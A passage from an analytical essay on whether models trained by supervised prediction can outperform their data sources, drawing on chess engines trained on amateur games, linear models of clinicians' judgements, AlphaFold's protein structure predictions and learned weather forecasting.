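The theory assumes that every player has a preference among the moves in every position, but after about move 15 almost every position in the data is unique. The network can therefore combine players' choices as a vote only if it treats similar positions as if they were the same. When Zhang and colleagues mapped the network's internal activity, positions with similar chances of winning tended to lie close together, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

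They attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity in its data. In their account, a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes. To test this, they measured how widely players' choices varied in positions that came up more than 100 times in a million games. The measure was the entropy of the moves divided by its largest possible value:

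$$\frac{-\sum_y f(y\mid x)\log_2 f(y\mid x)}{\log_2 |\mathcal{Y}|},$$

where |𝒴| is the number of legal moves. It is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if every legal move is equally common. On average it fell as the rating cap rose, as the explanation predicts.

This evidence is modest. It comes from only three datasets, which differ in skill as well as diversity. The common positions are mostly openings and endgames, but many games are decided in unique middlegame positions. Entropy measures how widely moves are spread, but it doesn't measure whether the most common move is good. All three models also ended up near 1500, so the limit might be the network, which had to track the pieces from text alone. Training the same network on games by much stronger players would help separate these explanations.

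Zhang and colleagues used a small artificial task that gave them more control. Five simulated experts sorted points into ten classes, each using a slightly wrong version of the true rule. When the researchers made these versions differ more from the true rule and from one another, a model trained on the experts' labels beat the best expert at low temperature. They also found that lower temperatures improved several language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages, though that comparison doesn't show that the models beat the people who wrote their training text.

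A rating of 1500 is ordinary for a club player. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) puts the average Lichess rating at 1525, with 5% of players below 1000 and 10% above 2000. ChessFormer 1000 learned from roughly the weakest 5% of the site's players and played about as well as the average player there. That is a large gain, but Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors does not show that a model can find solutions beyond those of a human expert. They also say they have no evidence of new abstract reasoning.

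### How many mistakes players share

The gain from a vote depends on how much people's mistakes overlap. The Maia models, which inspired Zhang and colleagues' study, can be used to estimate this overlap. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg took the network design of Leela, an engine that learns by playing against itself, and trained nine networks to predict human moves. Each learned from 12 million Lichess games in one 100-point rating band, the lowest starting at 1100 and the highest at 1900. Maia plays the move it gives the highest probability and doesn't look ahead, so its choice is a vote at zero temperature.

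Each Maia model was best at predicting players at or near its own level, and matched 51% to 53% of their moves (CSSLab, 2020). Even when a player made a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen to be captured, Maia predicted the exact move more than 25% of the time. CSSLab, the research group behind Maia, had thought that blunders might be random and more frequent among weaker players, which would have made them impossible to predict. Since Maia plays the moves it predicts, it would have made the blunders it predicted, so by this estimate a vote would keep at least a quarter of the worst mistakes.

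In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues show a tempting but wrong pawn move that their models predict players will stop making at a rating of around 1500. A model trained only on weaker players' games would make that move regardless of the number of games.

Maia provides a second test of whether models outplay the players they imitate. Zhang and colleagues report that the model trained on players rated 1100 to 1200 consistently plays at about 1500, and the bot's Lichess profile has shown a rating of 1459 in blitz (fast chess). Anderson and colleagues write that every Maia model plays better than the players in its training data. They compare the weakest one to a committee of 1100-rated players whose individual mistakes average out.

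Not every model outplays the players it learned from. The strongest Maia bot, trained on players rated in the 1900s, has had Lichess blitz ratings of 1644 and later 1686, over 200 points below those players. These numbers are rough, because a bot's rating depends on who chooses to play it and people can repeat a line that has beaten it before. But a test on chess puzzles published on Lichess found the same pattern. When a solution counted if at least the first move was right, the models trained at 1100, 1500 and 1900 performed at 1411, 1434 and 1435.

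An 800-point difference between the teachers therefore produced a difference of roughly 200 points or less between the models. One plausible reason is that a 1900-rated player's strength lies partly in calculating ahead, which a network that answers immediately cannot do. The models also agree with each other far more than their teachers' ratings would imply. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that the 1100 and 1900 models chose the same move in 65% of positions. Maia receives the board position as input, so difficulty tracking pieces through text can't explain why its strongest version did not outplay its teachers. In both projects, the gain was largest for models trained on the weakest players and disappeared by the top of the range.

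### Equations that beat the clinicians they copied

Psychologists had found the same effect with single experts half a century earlier. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists who had each used 11 scores from a personality questionnaire to rate how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the 11 scores to that person's ratings, without using the patients' diagnoses. The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of .28 with the diagnoses, and the typical formula's had .31. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reports that the formula was more accurate than the psychologist in 26 of the 29 cases.

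Goldberg's explanation is that people have off days. A tired or distracted clinician may rate the same profile differently on Monday and Friday, while a formula gives it the same score every time. A formula also loses something, because a clinician may notice real patterns that no weighted sum can express. The difference in correlation between the formula and the person is

$$\Delta = G R_e (1-R_s) - C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}.$$

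Here R_e measures how well the best weighted sum predicts the diagnoses, and R_s measures how well a weighted sum predicts the psychologist's judgements. G measures how closely the two sums agree. C measures the validity of the part of the psychologist's judgements that the second sum doesn't predict. For the typical psychologist, consistency added about .07 and the lost patterns subtracted about .05.

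The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings had a correlation of .35 with the diagnoses, better than the typical individual. A formula fitted to that average did slightly worse, at .33. Averaging had already removed much of the inconsistency, so there was less for the formula to remove, and it still lost the valid patterns. The average did not meet Zhang and colleagues' standard of surpassing the best individual, who reached .39. The best of the formulas fitted to psychologists' ratings met it, at .43, but nobody could have picked out that formula without knowing the diagnoses. A formula fitted to the diagnoses reached .46.

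Dawes collected five such comparisons and added two kinds of formula, one with random weights and one with equal weights. In both, a person decided only whether each piece of information counted for or against the outcome. The numbers below are average correlations with the correct answer.

| Task | Judges | Formulas fitted to judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling psychosis from neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 |
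| Predicting grades (judges at Illinois) | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 |
| Predicting the same grades (judges at Oregon) | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 |
| Predicting how faculty rate students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 |
| Estimating values assigned to ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 |

The fitted formulas beat the judges every time, but formulas with random weights usually did as well as the fitted ones or better. The formulas' accuracy therefore depended little on the particular weights the experts used. The experts' main contribution was knowing which factors mattered and whether each one raised or lowered the prediction, and the rest of the accuracy came from adding the factors consistently. The parallel with chess is looser because researchers had chosen a form of equation that suits such tasks, whereas ChessFormer had to learn even the rules from the games.

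Dawes knew of one published exception. In a study of 43 bank loan officers who judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, the officers were right 74% of the time and formulas fitted to their judgements 72%. Goldberg reanalysed the data after rescaling some very lopsided financial ratios, and found that 72% of the formulas beat the officers they were fitted to. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined studies from several fields and again found the formulas more successful than the people, especially where the right answer was objective.

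### Specialists, and facts nobody wrote down

Even when most people in a group share a misconception, someone in it may know better. Abreu and colleagues describe three ways a model can surpass its sources, called denoising, selection and generalisation, and they tested each with invented facts. They took a network of real facts and replaced the names of people, places and other entities with fictional ones. Simulated experts then wrote paragraphs based on their own partly false versions of the network. A language model trained on these paragraphs completed statements of fact, and the researchers scored its answers against the true network.

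Denoising is the vote described above, and it works when errors are independent. A correct answer that only one expert in five knows can still win easily if the other experts' wrong answers differ from one another. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

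Selection works when people write more about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 10% of the time in the other's. On a test that covers both fields equally, each scores 50%. If the lawyer writes 90% of the text about law and the cryptographer writes 90% of the text about cryptography, a model that copies the mixture will be right 82% of the time in both fields (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The model doesn't need a lower temperature to beat both experts, because the proof that copying can't do so assumes that all experts cover the same topics in the same proportions.

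For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that surpassing both in this way requires

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(f_a)-r_x(f_b))\,(g(a\mid x)-g(b\mid x))\big] > 0,$$

where r is an expert's expected score on question x and g is the share of the text on x that the expert wrote. In words, whoever is better on a topic must also tend to write more about it. In their experiment, each expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts, concentrated in certain areas. With enough experts the model became almost perfectly accurate, and it did better the more the experts kept to subjects they knew. The wrong facts still appear to have been random, so some of this gain may have come from denoising. Real misconceptions would be a harder test, particularly on subjects where the people who know least write the most.

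Generalisation is the most interesting of the three for premise 4, because no expert knows the answer. The question might ask for the capital of the country where a person was born, when one expert knows only the country and another knows only its capital. A model could answer by combining the two facts. Abreu and colleagues argue that it will learn to do this if it favours simple rules and combining facts is a simpler rule than memorising every answer. To teach the model the form of the question, they included up to 80,000 examples of combined facts where a single expert knew both.

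Results were much weaker here. With all the examples, the model got 34% of the new combinations right, compared with 20% for guesses from simple associations between words. It recalled the individual facts almost perfectly, so the difficulty was in combining them. Rewording the paragraphs in more varied ways raised the score to 37%. Letting the model write down the intermediate step raised it above 60%, but an expert had supplied each step, so the model only had to select among them.

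Abreu and colleagues add that their scheme doesn't cover the discovery of new skills. Every correct answer in their tests followed from facts that some expert had already written down. A new chess strategy or method of proof might not follow from anything in the data.

### How far a better use of human data can go

Premise 4 is false as a general rule. ChessFormer's labels were the moves of weak amateurs, and Goldberg's formulas used only the clinicians' own ratings, yet both could do better than the people they copied. A system's success therefore can't be credited to richer data without checking how much of it a vote or a good mixture of specialists would have achieved with human data alone.

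The gain is limited because a vote can do no better than the most common choice in each situation, and more games from the same players only make that choice easier to identify. Selection raises the limit to what anyone in the group knows and writes about often enough, and generalisation adds some of what follows from that knowledge. None of the chess models described here came close to the best human players. The experiments challenge premise 4 if "superhuman" only means doing better than the people in the data, but they do little to challenge it under stronger definitions.

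Repeating the process probably wouldn't help much. A new model could be trained on thousands of games that ChessFormer played at its lowest temperature, but those games would have few scattered mistakes left to remove, and the new model would inherit the shared ones. Goldberg's result for the averaged clinicians suggests the same, since copying them a second time gained nothing. Chess models that play at grandmaster level without search were trained on an engine's evaluations. Leela, which learns from its own games and also uses search, reached what McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg call superhuman play with no more than the 12 million games used to train each Maia.

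## Protein structure prediction, where experiments supply the answers

ChessFormer's labels were amateurs' moves, whereas the labels used to train a network to predict protein shapes are laboratory measurements, which no person could have supplied by judgement.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of 20 common kinds, and a typical chain has a few hundred of them. In a cell the chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. The task is to predict the positions of the atoms from the order of the amino acids. Nobody can do this by looking at the sequence. If each amino acid in a chain of 100 could take three positions relative to its neighbour, the chain would have 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes. A program could simulate the forces between the atoms, but Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) say in *Highly accurate protein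 structure prediction with AlphaFold* that this takes too much computation for even moderate-sized proteins.

Laboratories can measure a protein's shape directly, but each protein takes months to years of work. By 2021 they had measured about 100,000 different proteins, out of billions of known sequences. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports that, after decades of effort, measured structures covered 17% of the amino acids in human proteins. The useful comparisons for a prediction program are therefore with other programs, often run by experts, and with laboratory measurements.

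### From a sequence to a shape

AlphaFold 2, built by Google's AI company DeepMind, starts with a protein's sequence and searches databases for similar sequences from other organisms. One of these databases covers 2.2 billion sequences. The program places the matches in rows, with corresponding positions in the same column, to form a multiple sequence alignment. If a laboratory has already measured the structure of a similar protein, the program can also use that structure as a template.

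The alignment carries information about shape because, as *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* puts it, amino acids in contact tend to show correlated mutations. Suppose positions 12 and 87 touch, and one has a positive charge and the other a negative one. A mutation that flips the charge at position 12 makes the two repel each other and may ruin the protein, unless another mutation flips position 87 as well. Among the surviving relatives, 45% might have plus and minus, 45% minus and plus, and only 5% each of the two matching combinations. The mutual information between the columns measures the pattern:

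$$I=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\log_2\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}\approx 0.53\text{ bits}.$$

If the two positions varied independently, each combination would make up 25% and the mutual information I would be zero. Each column alone would have the same frequencies in both cases.

Two positions can be correlated without touching. If position 12 touches 87 and 87 touches 140, then 12 and 140 may vary together. Related proteins also share mutations simply because they inherited them from a common ancestor. Many earlier programs computed a fixed statistic from the alignment and passed it to a network. AlphaFold 2 takes the alignment itself as input and learns to interpret it, partly by predicting amino acids hidden during training.

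The main part of the network, the Evoformer, works on two tables. One is the alignment, which has a row for each related sequence and a column for each position. The other has an entry for every pair of positions and comes to represent their spatial relationship. For each pair, each of the Evoformer's 48 blocks combines the two positions' columns across all the sequences and adds the result to the pair's entry. The pair entries in turn influence which positions the network relates to one another when it next processes the alignment.

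The pair table also has to be consistent with a real object. If position i is 5 ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre) from j, and j is 6 Å from k, then i and k can be at most 11 Å apart. DeepMind's engineers therefore made the network update each pair using the other two sides of every triangle it belongs to. They programmed in only the pattern of this calculation, not the distances.

The structure module then builds the shape. It treats each amino acid's backbone as a rigid piece that can move and turn freely, and all the pieces start at the same point. The pieces can separate during the process, which breaks the chain but lets the network correct one region without moving the rest. Other small networks predict the side-chain angles and estimate how accurate each part of the prediction is. Finally, a conventional physics program removes clashes and stretched bonds, though this doesn't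 make the prediction more accurate.

The network feeds its output back in as input and repeats the whole process, which is called recycling. To track how the predicted shape changes, Jumper and colleagues trained extra structure modules to read out a shape after every block, which gave 192 intermediate shapes over four passes. For one bacterial transport protein, the network reached the final shape within the first few layers. For ORF8, a protein of the virus that causes Covid-19, it rearranged large parts many times and needed nearly its full depth.

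### What the labels are and who made them

During training, a loss compares the predicted atoms with the measured ones. It lines up the two structures on one amino acid, measures how far every atom is from its proper place, and repeats this for each amino acid in the chain. If T_k describes the position and orientation of amino acid k, x_i is the position of atom i, and stars mark the measured values, the loss is in essence

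$$\frac{1}{KN}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min\!\Big(c,\;\big\lVert T_k^{-1}x_i-(T_k^{*})^{-1}x_i^{*}\big\rVert\Big).$$

The cap c keeps a few badly misplaced atoms from dominating the loss. Moving or turning the whole protein leaves the loss unchanged, but a mirror image gets a high loss, which is correct because proteins have a handedness.

Several further losses go with this one, and their labels come from different places.

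| Label | Source |
|---|---|
| Positions of atoms and distances between amino acids | Laboratory structures |
| Amino acids hidden in the alignment | Sequences read from organisms |
| Accuracy of the network's own prediction | Comparison with the laboratory structure |
| Shapes for about 356,000 more sequences | An earlier AlphaFold network |

The laboratory structures come from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where researchers deposit their results. AlphaFold 2 trained on structures released up to April 2018. Like biopsy results, these labels involve some human judgement, because someone has to fit atoms to the measurements. But the measurements closely constrain the answer, and the protein's shape does not depend on what the biologist expected.

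In the work behind the table's last row, Jumper and colleagues trained one network on measured structures, used it to predict shapes for sequences without labels, and kept the high-confidence predictions. They then trained a new network from scratch, drawing 75% of its examples from these predictions and 25% from the Protein Data Bank. Accuracy rose considerably. Retraining a chess model on its own games would probably improve it little, but this retraining helped because the new network had a harder task than the old one. It had to predict the same shapes from thinned-out alignments and cropped chains, which gave it less information than the full alignments the old network had used. The new network could still learn the old one's high-confidence mistakes.

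This step comes closer to outcome-directed reinforcement learning than anything else in AlphaFold's training, because the network produced the examples, which were then filtered by a score. But the score was the network's own estimate of its accuracy, which it had learned to make from measured structures. Nobody tested the new predictions in a laboratory and rewarded the good ones. Jumper and colleagues also say that the same design reaches high accuracy when trained on the Protein Data Bank alone. Premise 2 therefore holds for AlphaFold 2 even if this step is called reinforcement learning.

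### The blind test of 2020

The field has an unusually good test in CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, held every two years since 1994. Laboratories about to determine a protein's structure provide its sequence, research groups submit predictions, and independent assessors later compare these with the measured structure. Nobody can train on the answers because they aren't public yet. Progress was slow from the mid-1990s to 2016, according to *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*, and difficult proteins remained intractable. In 2018, the first version of AlphaFold, which had a quite different design from AlphaFold 2, ranked first.

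*Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction* explains that CASP's usual score, the GDT, is the average of the percentages of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å of their measured positions. If those percentages were 60%, 80%, 95% and 100%, the score would be about 84. *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* gives a rule of thumb that random predictions score around 20, a roughly correct overall shape scores about 50, and scores above 90 require the details to be right too. Its author had not expected predictions for most proteins to reach 90 until the late 2020s.

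AlphaFold 2's median score in 2020 was 92.4 overall and 87 on the hardest proteins, where it was about 25 points ahead of the next best predictions. The table also gives the typical errors that Jumper and colleagues report and each group's total in CASP's official ranking, which is the sum over all targets of how many standard deviations the group scored above the average.

| | AlphaFold 2 | Next best |
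|---|---|---|
| Median error, backbone | 0.96 Å | 2.8 Å |
| Median error, all atoms | 1.5 Å | 3.5 Å |
| Summed ranking score | 244.0 | 90.8 |

DeepMind entered the contest as a human team, and its staff intervened in some predictions, but a later version did equally well without intervention. The result also held up outside the contest. Jumper and colleagues tested 3,144 protein chains that laboratories had released after the training data ended and that had no close match in that data. The median backbone error was 1.46 Å, close to the width of a carbon atom, which is about 1.4 Å.

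This meets the standard of beating experts who have their tools, since the losing groups were specialists with the best software of the time. It is less clear whether it meets the standard of beating the laboratory. Most predictions were at best about as accurate as an experiment. But *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures* describes three proteins from the 2020 contest that laboratories had studied by nuclear magnetic resonance, which measures proteins in solution. For two of them, AlphaFold's prediction fitted the raw data as well as or better than the structure the laboratory had worked out from those data. For the third, a protein that moves a lot, the laboratory's structure fitted better. A model can be more accurate than some of its labels because individual errors average out over many examples, as with the doctors' estimates discussed earlier.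 Even a prediction that is only as accurate as an experiment has a large practical advantage when it takes minutes and the experiment takes months.

### From AlphaFold 3 to CASP17

No group stood out at the next contest, in 2022. *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15* (2023) reports that most of the best-scoring groups used AlphaFold 2 in some way, often with deeper alignments. Predictions of protein complexes, in which several chains fit together, also became much more accurate that year.

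AlphaFold 3 followed in 2024 and also handles DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules. *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* describes it alongside RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Boltz and Chai, which cover a similar range. Elofsson (2025), in *AlphaFold3 at CASP16*, found AlphaFold 3 slightly better than AlphaFold 2 on protein complexes, but the difference disappeared when AlphaFold 2 generated a very large number of candidate structures for each protein.

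There may be little left to gain in predicting the structures of single proteins. No group of assessed targets had a wrong overall fold in 2024, according to *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*. In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) think that for most proteins, predictions agree with experiments about as closely as experimental uncertainty allows. In three cases, an assessor could suggest corrections to the measured structures.

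Expert groups still slightly outperform the standard AlphaFold 3 program. Liu, Neupane and Cheng (2025), in *Boosting AlphaFold Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction through MSA Engineering*, did so by building several alternative alignments, generating many candidate shapes and combining methods of ranking them. But this expertise is increasingly built into software. Moult, Fidelis and colleagues (2007), in *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction*, reported that automatic servers were catching up with human modelling teams, and in 2024 a server had the best results on single proteins.

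Older, physics-based methods add more where AlphaFold is weak. Antibodies bound to their targets are notoriously hard to predict. One of the most successful groups combined several versions of AlphaFold with a traditional docking program, which tries out ways of fitting two molecules together. Scores were still poor in three of the eight cases, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues could not tell how much the docking contributed to the success. For RNA, a chemical relative of DNA that also folds, learned methods were no better than traditional ones, and the best group used both. Nearly all the RNA predictions were poor unless a laboratory had already measured a similar structure.

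CASP (2026) called the 2024 results a sign of "a performance plateau" and aimed its 2026 round at these weaknesses. The 2026 results came out around the conference in Rome on 30 November. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, an article for China's Xinhua news agency, report that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin placed first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. Its system gathers extra evolutionary data, runs several prediction engines side by side and picks the most promising shape. The article gives placings but no accuracy scores, so the system may have beaten its competitors without being much more accurate than the 2024 systems.

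New models have also appeared outside the contest. Callaway and Naddaf (2026), in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*, describe an open atlas of structures predicted by ESMFold2. Tamarind Bio reports in *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3* that its own tests confirmed that ESMFold2 and two other open models beat AlphaFold 3. The company runs such models for customers, which is a reason for caution, though it also says that many earlier claims of this kind failed independent scrutiny.

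### Whether the data made the difference

Jumper and colleagues tested the effect of the data alone by predicting the 2020 contest's proteins again with the same trained networks but smaller sequence collections. Removing one large database lowered the average GDT by 0.4 points, removing another lowered it by 0.7, and removing both lowered it by 6.1. The databases overlap, so either one mostly made up for the loss of the other. Most proteins' scores hardly changed, but a few fell by more than 20 points. Accuracy drops substantially when a typical position in the alignment has fewer than about 30 related sequences, and sequences beyond roughly 100 help little.

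Missing data may also explain why immune complexes are so difficult to predict. When two proteins have worked together for millions of years, a mutation in one can favour a matching mutation in the other, and the correlation shows where they touch. An antibody arises within one animal's lifetime, so its contact with a virus leaves no such correlation. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think this is the likely reason for the difficulty. They likewise suspect that RNA prediction is limited mainly by a shortage of measured structures, though RNA's different chemistry could also be a cause.

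*Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested how well coding agents, which are language models that write and run their own programs, could predict protein structures. The agents did reasonably well with access to sequence and structure databases and much worse without it. They are not examples of supervised prediction alone, but their results suggest that even capable general-purpose AI systems depend on the same data.

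The evidence that data were enough is much weaker. The Protein Data Bank is public, and several of DeepMind's competitors in 2020 used its largest sequence database. With much the same information, the next best method had a median error almost three times DeepMind's. Computing power doesn't seem to explain the whole gap either, since one training run took about 11 days on 128 of Google's TPU processor cores. Much of the advantage must have come from the design, including the triangle updates and the free-floating pieces, which people had built from their knowledge of geometry and proteins. Jumper and colleagues say that this let the network learn "far more efficiently from the limited data". The measurements put the limit on performance far above human judgement, but Premise 4 leaves out the design, which brought the network much closer to that limit.

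The people who made the measurements also deserve some of the credit. Rothman (2023), in *Starting at Go*, stresses that AlphaFold built on decades of experiments and on earlier statistical methods. Repeating this success in another field requires a comparable archive of measurements, and for many questions no one has decided what to measure.

Researchers also selected designs by their scores. A laboratory tries many versions of a network, keeps the ones that predict better, and publishes ideas that others try in turn. CASP has scored the field's methods for three decades. This is a search over designs, carried out by people and guided by results. It could have given the network little information directly, because picking the best of 1,000 designs conveys at most about 10 bits, while a single measured structure contains thousands of coordinates. But one good design choice can raise a score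 by many points, so selection can matter a lot even though it conveys few bits. Researchers select designs this way for nearly every trained model. This doesn't make the network's own training reinforcement learning, but the description "trained only to predict" leaves out a good deal of trial and error by people with a goal.

### Whether evolution counts as a reward

Natural selection raises a more serious doubt about premise 2. Organisms vary, those with working proteins tend to survive, and their sequences become more common, which looks a lot like outcome-directed reinforcement learning. Since the source of a model's data matters as well as its training, one could argue that AlphaFold got its strength from an enormous process of reward.

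AlphaFold uses traces of natural selection, but it does not copy a strategy that selection found. Evolution produced proteins that fold through physics, but it did not predict their structures. The related sequences are clues in AlphaFold's input, while its main labels are the positions of atoms, measured by instruments. By contrast, when a network learns from a chess engine's ratings of positions, the engine has already solved the network's problem, and the network copies the solution.

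So premise 2 still holds for AlphaFold under the argument's definition of reinforcement learning. The doubt is a stronger objection to premise 5. Evolution involved an immense number of trials in which a bad change could be fatal, and the survivors can now be sequenced cheaply. In a field where no such trials had taken place, a developer might have to run them, and one way to do so is with an agent that acts and learns from the results.

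### Physics or familiar patterns

A network that has learned the physics of folding should be able to predict the structures of molecules unlike any in its training data, whereas one that has learned only which sequences go with which known shapes should fail on them.

There is some evidence of the former. *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* describes a test in which AlphaFold 2 judged candidate structures without any related sequences. The candidates for each protein in the 2020 contest were 150 predictions from other groups' servers. AlphaFold's confidence scores picked out good candidates better than every specialised method in the contest, so it had learned something about correct structures that does not depend on correlated mutations. On one theory, outlined in *Unmasking AlphaFold to integrate experiments and predictions in multimeric complexes*,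 the network has learned an approximate energy landscape, in which stable shapes are low points. In this account, the Evoformer uses the alignment to find the right region of the landscape, and the structure module finds the lowest point there.

The test result can be explained without the theory, however. Other programs had already found plausible candidate shapes, mostly with the help of evolutionary data, and AlphaFold may have recognised the best of them from how folded proteins usually look, without calculating forces. One of its other successes suggests this too. It placed the side chains around a zinc ion correctly although the zinc was not in its input. Physical forces alone would be unlikely to arrange those side chains around an empty space, but the Protein Data Bank contains many similar sites with the metal in place. Jumper and colleagues say that the network predicts the structure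 most likely to appear in that archive.

Results on unfamiliar molecules also support the more modest reading. In 2024, AlphaFold 3 placed small drug-like molecules on proteins with a median error of just over 1 Å, far better than a widely used traditional program. But many of those molecules resembled ones in the archive, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues cite a study in which performance fell dramatically on novel combinations. Predictions of how strongly molecules bind were poor and did not improve when the organisers supplied the measured structures. In *Physics-informed deep learning*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn that purely learned models sometimes produce physically improbable shapes, and recommend building physical rules into the models.

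Proteins that move pose a more basic problem because an archive entry usually records a single shape, often of a protein packed into a crystal. Many proteins switch between several shapes as they work, and some parts never settle into one, so a network can match its labels perfectly and still miss the other shapes. Ten targets in the 2024 contest had several distinct shapes. The assessors counted five as partial successes, and groups accurately predicted a previously unknown shape for only one. The contest also included a flexible link of six amino acids between two parts of a bacterial protein. Groups could submit up to 1,000 shapes for it and say how common each was. None of the 35 submissions came close to matching both kinds of experimental data.

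## Weather forecasting, where time supplies the answers

Measuring one protein can take a laboratory months, but the label for a weather forecast is available as soon as the predicted weather is observed. Weather services had recorded these observations for decades before anyone trained a network on them.

### Physics forecasts and the record they leave

A conventional forecast is a simulation. A computer divides the atmosphere into boxes, stores the temperature, pressure, humidity and wind in each, and uses the laws of physics to calculate their values a few minutes later. It repeats this step until it reaches the time being forecast. It uses approximate formulas for processes smaller than a box, such as individual clouds. The atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in the starting state grow. Weather centres therefore run an ensemble, a set of simulations with slightly different starting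 states, and use the spread among them to judge how uncertain the forecast is. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) calls the ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts the long-standing "gold standard" for physics-based ensembles.

A simulation needs a starting value for every box, but instruments cover only some of them. Weather centres fill the gaps by taking a recent short forecast and correcting it with new observations. For a single temperature, the simplest version of the correction is

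$$x_a = x_f + K\,(y - x_f),$$

where x_f is the short forecast, y is the measurement, and K is a number between 0 and 1 that is larger when the measurement is more reliable than the forecast. If the forecast is 12 degrees, the thermometer reads 14 and K is 0.75, the corrected value is 13.5. Where no instrument is near, K is zero and the physics forecast stands. Real systems correct millions of values together and let each observation adjust its surroundings too.

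Forecasters call the result an analysis. A reanalysis applies one modern version of the procedure to decades of old observations, which gives the best available reconstruction of past weather. Most learned models train on ERA5, the European Centre's reanalysis. Rasp and colleagues used its hourly record from 1959 to 2015. That record contains about half a million states of the atmosphere, though states an hour apart are very similar.

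### A learned forecast, six hours at a time

WeatherNext 3, which Google announced in September 2026, starts from two analyses six hours apart and recent satellite images. It predicts the next six hours, then takes its own prediction as the newest state and predicts the six hours after that. Sixty such steps make a 15-day forecast:

$$\hat W_{n+1} = f(\hat W_n,\ \hat W_{n-1},\ \xi_n).$$

Here Ŵ_n is the predicted weather in the nth six-hour window, and ξ_n is a set of random numbers that lets the same starting state lead to different forecasts. The function f is a neural network that does not include the equations of motion. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center, told Michigan Public (2025) that such models find patterns in historical records that are too subtle for a person to extract.

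For most of training, the model predicts each step from recorded weather. In a real forecast, it has recorded weather only for the first step and must predict each later step from its own slightly wrong output. Rasp and colleagues therefore finish training with chains of two to eight steps, in which the model continues from its own predictions and the loss compares each one with the recorded weather.

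These chains are still supervised prediction, even though the model produces some of its own inputs, somewhat as a chess program does when it plays against itself. The recorded weather for noon on a given day is the same whatever the model predicted for that morning. While a chess program can get better results by steering games toward positions it plays well, a weather model can't lower its loss by drifting toward calm weather that is easy to forecast, because the loss still compares its forecast with the recorded weather.

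### Why a blurred forecast can score well

A model trained on squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes, which can be misleading on a weather map. Suppose a cyclone is equally likely to hit either of two ports, bringing 60-knot winds to the one it hits and leaving 10-knot winds at the other. Forecasting 35 knots at both ports minimises the expected squared error, but it shows two weak storms instead of one strong one.

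The usual remedy is to generate several forecasts and score them together with the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. During training, WeatherNext 3 makes two forecasts, x₁ and x₂, from the same starting state with different random numbers. If y is what happened, the loss for one value is

$$\tfrac12\big(|x_1-y|+|x_2-y|\big)-\tfrac12\,|x_1-x_2|.$$

The first part rewards forecasts close to the outcome, and the second rewards forecasts that differ from each other. In the earlier example of a day that will be either 10 or 20 degrees with equal probability, a model that always predicts 15 has an average loss of 5. A model that picks 10 or 20 at random for each forecast has an average loss of 2.5, because the second part rewards the differences between its forecasts. Squared error would reverse the ranking, with a loss of 25 for the model that always predicts 15 and 50 for the one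 that picks at random. With CRPS, the lowest expected loss comes from forecasts that vary as much as the weather does.

WeatherNext 3 applies this loss mostly to each place and time separately, so a single forecast can contain patterns that make no physical sense as long as the values at each point vary correctly. Rasp and colleagues found faint hexagons, caused by the mesh that the network uses to represent the globe, in some of the rain maps, but still judged the forecasts largely realistic.

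Google DeepMind's earlier models moved from single forecasts to ensembles. GraphCast, published in 2023, was trained to minimise squared error. Its developers reported that it beat the European Centre's high-resolution physics model on about 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and forecast length. The comparison somewhat favoured GraphCast, because scoring a model by the loss it trained on gives it an advantage over a physics model, which optimises no such score (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*). GenCast, which followed about a year later, produces an ensemble by diffusion, a method that starts from random noise and refines it into a possible state of the weather. Its developers reported that it beat the European Centre's ensemble on 97% of 1,320 combinations. That comparison is fairer, because both systems produce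 a range of possible futures.

### Beating the physics model that helped to make the labels

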